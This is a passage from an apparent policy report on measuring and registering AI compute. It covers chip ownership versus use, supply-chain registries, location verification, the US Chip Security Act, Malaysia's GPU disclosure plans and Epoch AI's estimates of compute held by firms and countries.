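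It is also unclear when different customers' compute should be added together. The November rule counts compute across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not clearly settle whether separate restricted customers count jointly. If two unrelated Chinese companies rented 500 H100s each, each would have 7.9 million TPP, below the rule's threshold of 12 million, but together they would have 15.8 million. This is easier to handle in national accounts, where each company gets its own entry and both count towards China's total.

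Some gaps come from missing information. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China when The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported on its plans. An analyst in the article says that most operators have confidentiality agreements with clients, and that colocation firms, which provide space and power for other people's machines, may not know who uses the compute in the end. Malaysia's planned disclosures will also cover only chips subject to US export controls, so even a count by location would miss other AI chips.

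National Law Review points out that the text of the American rule does not cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States, because those chips were not exported. A Chinese company renting in Texas could use as much compute as one renting in Malaysia, but accounts built only from export records would show neither the Texas chips nor the company renting them.

### Developers that own almost no chips

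The difference between owning and using compute is greatest for some of the most advanced developers. Epoch AI finds that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which it estimates at more than a million H100-equivalents for each company at the end of 2025. A register of owners would therefore show almost no compute for either company. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026.

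Treating all of a company's chips as its AI laboratory's would overstate the compute that some laboratories have. Google's chips serve its laboratory, Google DeepMind, but they also support search and advertising, and Google rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind.

Counting compute by who uses it is harder when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's model Claude and runs it on Amazon's chips. Anthropic pays for that compute and records all the revenue. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch follows the companies' own accounting, so it includes this compute for Anthropic and tries to exclude it for OpenAI. This choice could change Epoch's estimates by around 10–25%.

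Assigning chips according to who receives the revenue from them makes sense for an estimate that starts from spending figures, but it would be a poor rule for an agreement, because companies could move compute from one account to another by rewriting a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of that revenue. Epoch's point that the developer may be unable to switch these chips to research is more useful. Chips that the developer can redirect belong in its account, and the rest belong in the cloud company's, with a note of whose model they run. This assigns the chips to whoever could use them to build the next model, regardless of how the contract divides revenue.

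### Companies, provinces and states

Large companies have chips in several countries, so a company's total is not simply part of one country's total. Provinces and US states complicate the count further, since they may own computing centres and also have many private ones on their territory. In the illustration below, one company and two public bodies, all belonging to the same country, hold 70,000 H100-equivalents.

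| Owner | In the province | Elsewhere in the country | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| National laboratory | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Company | 15,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

The province's total is 2,000 if it counts what its government owns and 20,000 if it counts everything on its territory. The country's total is 60,000 by location and 70,000 by ownership. If a clerk added the province's territorial total of 20,000 to the laboratory's 3,000 and the company's 65,000, the result would be 88,000, which counts 18,000 twice. Smaller accounts add up correctly to larger ones only if every layer uses the same basic entries, each recording a batch of identical chips with one site, one owner and one user.

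Government backing should be recorded separately from ownership. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies appear to own most of these projects, so a government that has paid for priority access may be able to use a lot of compute without owning any chips. Epoch's "China" category covers companies in mainland China, not the Chinese state.

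The withdrawn US Diffusion Rule was designed to keep country and company accounts separate. Chips licensed to an ordinary company counted against the host country's allocation. Once the company gained a special authorisation, its chips counted against its own allocation instead. This prevented double counting, but a country's tally no longer showed how much compute was inside its borders. Accounts that cover both countries and companies should list each entry by both company and territory, but use only one of those listings for any given total.

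### What to record

The new US reporting rules already ask for much of what is necessary. For certain shipments to American companies in five countries, exporters must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those reports describe a transaction. An account of stocks would also have to follow what happens to the chips afterwards, with entries like these:

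| Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Chip model and quantity | Totals in TPP, H100-equivalents or a later unit |
| Site, province and country | Totals by location, and inspections |
| Legal owner and ultimate parent, with shares | Totals by ownership |
| Operator | A contact who can confirm the count |
| Final user and ultimate parent, with capacity reserved | Totals by use |
| Intermediaries | Removal of duplicate rentals |
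| Government funding or priority access | Public holdings beyond what governments own |
| Dates of installation, change of user and retirement | Totals for any given day |

The user entry would be unmanageable if it changed with every hour-long rental. A workable compromise is to assign reserved capacity to the customer when the contract runs for, say, a month or more, and leave the rest with the cloud company as a general pool. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, so this would capture most of the compute it uses. The pool would need monitoring, because a customer could string together short rentals to stay out of the accounts. Adding up each corporate group's rentals over the month would catch the simplest form of this evasion.

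Published totals are best broken down by the chips' location and by the final user's ultimate parent. Inspectors can check the location, and the ultimate parent comes closest to showing who could develop a powerful model. Ownership is still worth recording because the owner usually knows where the chips are and who is paying to use them.

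## Recording chips from factory to data centre

Companies already hold most of the information that a chip registry (a record of individual chips, their owners, locations and transfers) would need. The designer knows how many chips it ordered, the manufacturer knows how many it made, and the data centre operator usually knows what it installed, but nobody combines these records. Combining them would be easiest early in the supply chain, where a handful of firms handle nearly every chip, and much harder once resellers are involved.

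### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. It sets each chip model's specifications, orders production from a contract manufacturer and keeps a list of its direct customers. If designers had to report to a registry, it would record each model's rated speed, the number on order and the first buyer.

Fabrication is at least as concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips use. TSMC's production logs show how many silicon wafers it has finished for each customer and design. One wafer yields several dozen large processors, some of them defective, so a wafer count puts an upper limit on the number of working chips.

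A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Two or three companies dominate HBM production, and the designers' figures can be checked against their delivery records. If a chip model carries eight stacks and the memory makers report delivering eight million stacks for it, at most a million of those chips can exist. If the designer reports only 800,000, somebody has to explain the other 1.6 million stacks, which could be in a warehouse, in defective chips or in unreported chips.

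Packaging is the earliest sensible point to open a registry entry for a chip, since before then there are only wafers and parts. Most manufacturers already give each finished chip a serial number. AI chips contain a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which helps distinguish them from phone processors made in the same factories, so a reporting duty can leave those out.

### From server to data centre

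Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE install the chips in servers, often eight to each. Their build records can link each chip's serial number to that of its server. Without that link, a shipping document for 500 servers would not show which chips had moved.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy from Nvidia, some from a server builder, and others through distributors. There are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. Distributors' reports would be easy to collect, but the buyer listed in them would often be a reseller.

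American exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the country. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings, but the government does not publish them. The carrier has the air waybill or bill of lading, which describes the contents and names the parties, and customs in the importing country has an import declaration. A customs category for servers can include machines without AI chips, so import statistics would be a poor substitute for a chip count.

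A data centre's own inventory is the most important record for establishing who holds which chips, but the law requires it less than any other record. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and that the general US record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, a class of pre-approved foreign sites, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

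### What an entry would contain

Take one of the 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian data centre from the earlier example. Its registry entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number, and ideally a secret key inside the chip | Manufacturer |
| Model | Nvidia H100 | Manufacturer |
| Rated capacity | TPP of 15,832 | Registry, from the model |
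| Seller | A server builder | Seller |
| Buyer | The Malaysian subsidiary | Buyer |
| Beneficial owner (whoever ultimately controls the buyer) | The Singaporean parent | Buyer, with a check against company registers |
| Site | A data centre in Johor | Operator |
| Date | The day of the latest change | Whoever reports the change |
| Status | Installed; alternatives include in transit, in storage, on rental, lost and scrapped | Current holder |

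The registry would keep the old entries when it added new ones, so that an investigator could follow a chip back to the factory.

The identifier is the hardest field to get right because anyone can print a serial number on a sticker. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men set up non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that were already gone. An inspector who compared the stickers with a registry would have found that they matched.

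A secret key built into the silicon is much harder to fake than a serial number. The registry sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the registry checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer supplied. The number changes every time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. Separate security chips that do this cost less than a dollar, while an AI chip costs $40,000 or more. For a registry, however, the key would have to be part of the AI chip itself so that nobody could move it to another one. A registry could still start with serial numbers and accept weaker evidence for older chips.

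### Sale, rental, resale, loss and scrapping

One proposed registry, run by an international non-profit, would cover most of what can happen to a chip after it leaves the factory. The seller and buyer would both confirm each transfer, and the registry would receive the details within about seven days. If only the seller had to confirm, a company that had diverted 500 chips could record a sale to a firm that never received them. When a company opens an account, the registry would check its identity and require it to declare who controls it. Two shell companies with the same hidden owner could still confirm a fake sale to each other, so it would also be useful to get a signature from the chip at its new site.

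A resale follows the same procedure, but fewer people have a reason to report it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips, though they may not deliberately ignore warning signs. The foreign reseller is liable, but proving a case may require company records that only another government can obtain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would assign responsibility for a diverted chip to its latest recorded holder. A distributor would then want every sale recorded promptly, because it would remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirmed the sale.

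Small sales need an exception because some chips that can train models also run video games, and few people would want an international body to know about their gaming computer. The non-profit design lets such a chip leave the registry when it is sold to a low-risk owner, as long as the retailer keeps an order number that investigators could use later. A large developer that bought up these chips would have to register them again, and retailers that moved large quantities off the registry would face audits.

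Under the design, rentals would be reported within seven days of starting, and the reports would be updated when the contract ends or changes. Cloud companies would need software to file these reports and updates automatically, with the customer's permission. The one-month cut-off suggested earlier would keep most short rentals out of the registry.

Owners would also report chips that are lost, stolen or destroyed, and a large loss would trigger an investigation. Companies that upgrade usually sell their old chips, so a claim to have scrapped 5,000 working H100s would be suspicious. Recyclers should also confirm the identifiers of the chips they receive, as buyers do in a sale.

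The design's most unusual feature is a refundable deposit. The manufacturer pays, for instance, 5% of a chip's price when it makes the chip, and whoever owns the chip in each of the next five years gets a fifth of the deposit. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit is $2,000 and each refund is $400. The owner of 10,000 such chips would receive $4 million a year for keeping its entries up to date. Only a few manufacturers need to cooperate for the deposits to be collected, so the scheme is easier to start than a treaty.

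A 5% deposit would not deter a smuggler whose customer will pay 20% extra. It would mainly help investigators detect missing chips, since an unclaimed refund would lead them to the last recorded owner. But a chip could disappear the day after one refund, and nobody would notice until the next was due. An owner could also collect the refund for a missing chip unless the refund required a cryptographically signed response from the chip.

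### Six companies or every factory

No registry records AI chips from factory to data centre. Belfield thinks one could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All six already have sophisticated systems for tracking what they make, buy and sell. TSMC could report most of the world's AI chip output, Nvidia could report the first buyers of its chips, and the other four could report their own large holdings. Unique identifiers for each chip, a full chain of custody and random audits would come later.

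Six reports would give a good estimate of the world total but a poor one for most countries. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips through a reseller would appear only as part of a distributor's order, if at all. Chips that AMD sold to smaller cloud companies would appear in TSMC's output but might have no recorded buyer.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tracking start at the factory. Every manufacturer of qualifying chips would register its plants with an international body and report production volumes, specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and large users' purchases. A separate database would track each finished chip by serial number and record its owner and declared use.

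This would be more complete than Belfield's six reports, but it needs agreement among many governments before it can work, whereas the United States and its allies could fairly soon ask six companies to report. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest putting the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter. This would not help if the original entry named a false buyer.

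Neither approach would capture chips made in China unless the Chinese government took part. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces, and a Chinese customer can install them without anything crossing a border. Foreign reports would therefore miss a larger share of China's compute as the country made more of its own chips. Belfield's plan assumes that the latest AI chips come entirely from participating countries. The standard-setting group that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest would draw on the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, whose production figures are the hardest to get.

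Foreign companies know something about China's capacity to make chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register of manufacturing equipment and materials, including lithography machines, photomasks, special gases and the equipment for making HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A record of what Chinese factories have imported would help to estimate the most they could produce, but it would not show how many working chips they made or who bought them. It would also become less useful as Chinese firms learned to build their own equipment.

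### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification tests whether a chip is at, or at least near, the location recorded in its registry entry. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the chip's signed answer takes to come back.

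Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. That is consistent with a data centre in Johor, just across the strait. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but a distant chip can't reply over fibre faster than light travels through it. An extra 8,000 kilometres of fibre adds about 80 milliseconds to the round trip, so a chip diverted from Europe to China would be much easier to detect than Belfield's figure of a few microseconds suggests.

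A successful check proves that one chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, provided nobody has extracted its key. It doesn't identify the building or the user. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's precision as relatively low and expect it to take two to four years to put in place. Avellar and Grunewald think it will take about a year, because modern chips can already prove their identity. A low-precision check can show that a chip is not in China, but it may not settle which of two neighbouring countries should count it. The 300-kilometre circle in the example covers Singapore, Johor and part of Indonesia.

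The method also can't detect a chip that is switched off in a crate or warehouse. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. A registry would help, because if a shipment was due to be installed in March and none of its chips has responded by May, someone can ask the last recorded holder where they are.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Customers install it on their servers to report which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small amount of compute compared with what OpenAI alone uses.

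According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool works on three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, offer cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. H100s belong to the oldest generation, so reports about them are easier to fake. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

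### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill before the US Congress that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification as a condition of exporting AI chips. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also said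 they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But less than three weeks later the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

The bill has become more flexible since 2025. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, gives the department a year instead of 180 days. Exporters could satisfy it with periodic audits at the customer's site, with statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or with location signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found the signals to be the cheapest of these options. They are also the hardest to evade.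 The amendment rules out mandatory hardware changes for location checks, as well as "kill switches" that could disable a chip remotely.

Both versions would allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user, which is the closest either comes to a registry. The June text would let officials demand the necessary information from designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so even a complete record would omit the domestic data centres of most American hyperscalers.

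The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by early November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final package. People familiar with the matter told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the bill had changed little. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

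### Reporting duties elsewhere

Governments have asked for information about large data centres for other reasons, but none of the results is a record of total compute. The 2023 US executive order came closest. It applied to machines that met both the speed threshold and a minimum networking speed of 100 gigabits per second, so it targeted those that could work together on one job. Ansari says the order proves that such reporting is administratively feasible, but accepts that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had a reason to lie. The order was revoked in January 2025, before the reporting could produce a useful series of figures.

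In the European Union, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report on their energy and water use since 2024. At the power needs given earlier, 500 kilowatts would run roughly 390 H100s, so the rule covers quite small sites. The reports help officials find data centres but do not list AI chips or their users.

China's industry ministry publishes national figures for computing capacity, and some provincial governments announce their own. Their format is closer to a compute account than that of the European reports. But outsiders can check little about a provincial total given in operations per second without chip models, owners or a common method, and adding the provincial totals could count a shared project twice.

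### Malaysia asks for a list

Malaysia has found it hard to police chips without a record of who bought them. In March 2025 its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. He said enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not." Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) reports that an investigation into servers sold through Singapore had found no evidence that the chips reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination.

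His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on November 12, 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) they import. By then 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were operating. Johari said that some tenants had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He added that the American authorities could always check with his government if they wanted confirmation of anything.

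In November, the United States began requiring permission for advanced chip shipments to four South-east Asian countries, and it expected Malaysia to help enforce the restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on December 1, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* quotes him asking, "How do they expect us to enforce". He had asked Washington for the importers' names. He said customs officials needed to know who Nvidia's data centre customers were so that they could create records and monitor whether the equipment later went elsewhere.

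Much of the list probably exists already. American exporters name the parties to each shipment in their filings, and Nvidia knows its direct customers. But a one-time list would soon be out of date, and where the named importer was a reseller or a landlord, Malaysian officials would still have to find out who had the chips. With a registry that both the American and Malaysian governments could consult, Malaysian officials would have each new buyer's name within days of the sale.

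The planned law would fill only part of the gap. The Straits Times reports that the government expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari has not said whether data centres must declare models and serial numbers. If they only have to report how many chips they hold, a tenant could ship out 1,000 H200s and bring in 1,000 much older GPUs without changing the reported total. Electricity readings might expose an operator that claimed thousands of chips and used hardly any power, but they would not reveal a swap between chips with similar power needs.

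The planned Malaysian law could miss Chinese chips in particular, because it exempts chips outside US export controls. On the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and producing chips there. If those companies made chips of their own design in Malaysia, both the law and an American list of importers might miss them.

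## Estimating totals from public evidence

Without a registry, the best public figures on who has how much compute come from outsiders. The most complete set is Epoch AI's four linked datasets, which cover chip sales, chip owners, chip users and large data centres. Because no company has to answer its questions, Epoch AI works from financial reports, press coverage, leaks, permits and satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in total by the end of 2025.

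### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. Dividing revenue by average price gives an estimate. For example, analysts thought the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, brought in a little over $12 billion in 2024 at roughly $12,000 each, which implies sales of about a million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 963,000 H20s, or 144,000 H100-equivalents.

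Most of Nvidia's revenue is harder to divide because the company sells several chip models at once. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue using executives' remarks to investors, such as one that Blackwell, then the newest generation, made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in early 2025. It then applies a range of prices from press and analyst reports, for example $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from such ranges, then publishes the median result and an interval that contains 90% of the results.

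Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the revenue model's estimates when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, not counting China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total was only 2% lower than Huang's, but it underestimated computing power by about 7% because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

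Google's TPUs have no market price because Google was the only buyer until 2026. It gets them through the chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom processors made up roughly 65% of that, and Google probably bought around 90% of them, for about $12 billion. To estimate a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the newest TPU. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

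The institute's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was far too high. In January 2026 the institute estimated 2.5 million chips and noted in the dataset that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. In February Amazon reported 1.4 million. The difference is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. The institute had based its estimate on the size of two Amazon campuses and on analysts' views of how much of Amazon's supply those campuses used. Even a later version of that model gives 1.9 million.

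Estimates for China depend on which analysts one believes. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 chips, which may count only those made entirely within China's own supply chain. Even if all of those were Huawei's better model, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, far below Epoch's interval. The interval reflects disagreement only among the analysts Epoch trusts, so it does not cover the full range of estimates.

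### Dividing the chips among owners

Amazon's and Google's own chips are easy to assign to an owner, because through 2025 the two companies kept them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. The company has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated these customers' shares, and Epoch AI combines their figures to estimate 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta in 2024.

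For 2025 the institute had few new analyst estimates, so it turned to the companies' capital spending. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so the institute raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, they pay 90% of the full price while the market average is 95%, so each dollar they spend buys about 1.06 times (95/90) as many chips as the average price implies.

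Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%. The table uses Epoch AI's separate estimates for the other owners. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and for everyone else come from subtraction, so they are rough.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
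|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | about 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | roughly 10% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3 million | about 16% |

American companies therefore owned at least three-quarters of the total. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 14%. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied more compute than Huawei and legal Nvidia sales combined.

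Shares by location look different. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database and China 15%. These figures are older than the ownership data, and China's share of ownership has fallen since. They also cover a selection of large machines instead of all chips sold. The gap between China's 15% here and its 5% share of ownership is therefore not a measure of foreign-owned or smuggled compute. Epoch AI's ownership data isn't broken down by location, so it can't provide the territorial totals that a national account would need.

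Figures for 2026 are less complete. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156 billion in the first quarter, on course for $770 billion over the year. Epoch AI estimates that with such spending growth, total compute doubles or triples in a year, which would bring the world total to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A single company's compute can grow faster than that. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, more than double what xAI held in December.

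### Counting from the buildings

The data-centre dataset instead builds up the total from estimates of individual sites. Researchers look for cooling equipment in satellite photographs, which indicates how much heat a site must remove and therefore how much power its computers draw. Permits and company statements help establish who owns the site and which chips it contains. A typical entry, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, lists 237 megawatts of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. An estimate for a single site could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

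Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the dataset launched with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 46% of operating AI compute, with an interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are still in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the photographs, which makes it harder for another group to repeat the work. A competing model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

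Coverage of China is growing. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre.

The four datasets are not fully independent, so an error in the sales figures affects all of them. Ownership figures start from the sales figures, the user figures for Google and Meta start from the ownership figures, and the 46% coverage estimate uses total sales as its denominator. A better check on the sales figures is Epoch AI's comparison between the silicon wafers, packaging and memory that its estimated chips would need and the amounts that suppliers produced.

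### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. It reports this capacity as electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips as follows.

| Step | Middle value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | none |
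| Allowance for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Does the figure cover only computing equipment? | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Is OpenAI's own figure accurate? | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of the computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Compute | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The final step depends on which chips OpenAI was renting. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A chip in a GB200 server draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of those provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. At 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s and 2.36 million if all were GB200s. The institute assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China about three months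 earlier, which gives an average of about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

The lower end of the interval comes largely from the possibility, which Epoch AI puts at 10%, that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and the rest of the building. If the building were very inefficient, the computers would get only 1.1 gigawatts, enough for about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doubts this reading partly because the resulting total would be surprisingly low. That is sensible, but it means that Epoch AI's expectations about the total influenced one of the inputs used to estimate it.

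A separate model estimates compute from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because its spending was rising, its annual rate at the end of each year was higher than that year's total. The model estimates this year-end rate and divides it by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, that cost is $13,140, so a company spending at a rate of $21.5 billion a year could rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The model's median estimate for the end of 2025 is also 1.64 million.

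| | From power | From spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | spending 32% higher |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | spending 6% lower |

### What the match is worth

The intervals in this table are too wide to show that the 2025 estimate is better than the 2024 one. If the errors in the two models were independent, estimates this uncertain would land within 6% of each other only about one time in six, so the close match for 2025 is partly luck. They would differ by at least as much as the 2024 pair about four times in ten, so that gap is not unusual.

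The match still makes it less likely that only one method has a large error. If OpenAI's gigawatts included an inefficient building, the true total would be about a million, and the spending model's estimate would have to be more than 60% too high.

Comparing the two estimates would not reveal mistakes that both methods share. Both probably omit the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Both also depend on figures that OpenAI released or reporters obtained. If a developer left a secret contract out of both its published capacity and its reported spending, the two estimates would agree but both be wrong. This matters little for a company that wants investors to know how much compute it has, but a government hiding compute from a treaty partner would have a strong reason to keep its figures consistent.

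### The other developers

Anthropic's total is harder to estimate. Its main power figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a rival that may have reasons to skew the number. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Using an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

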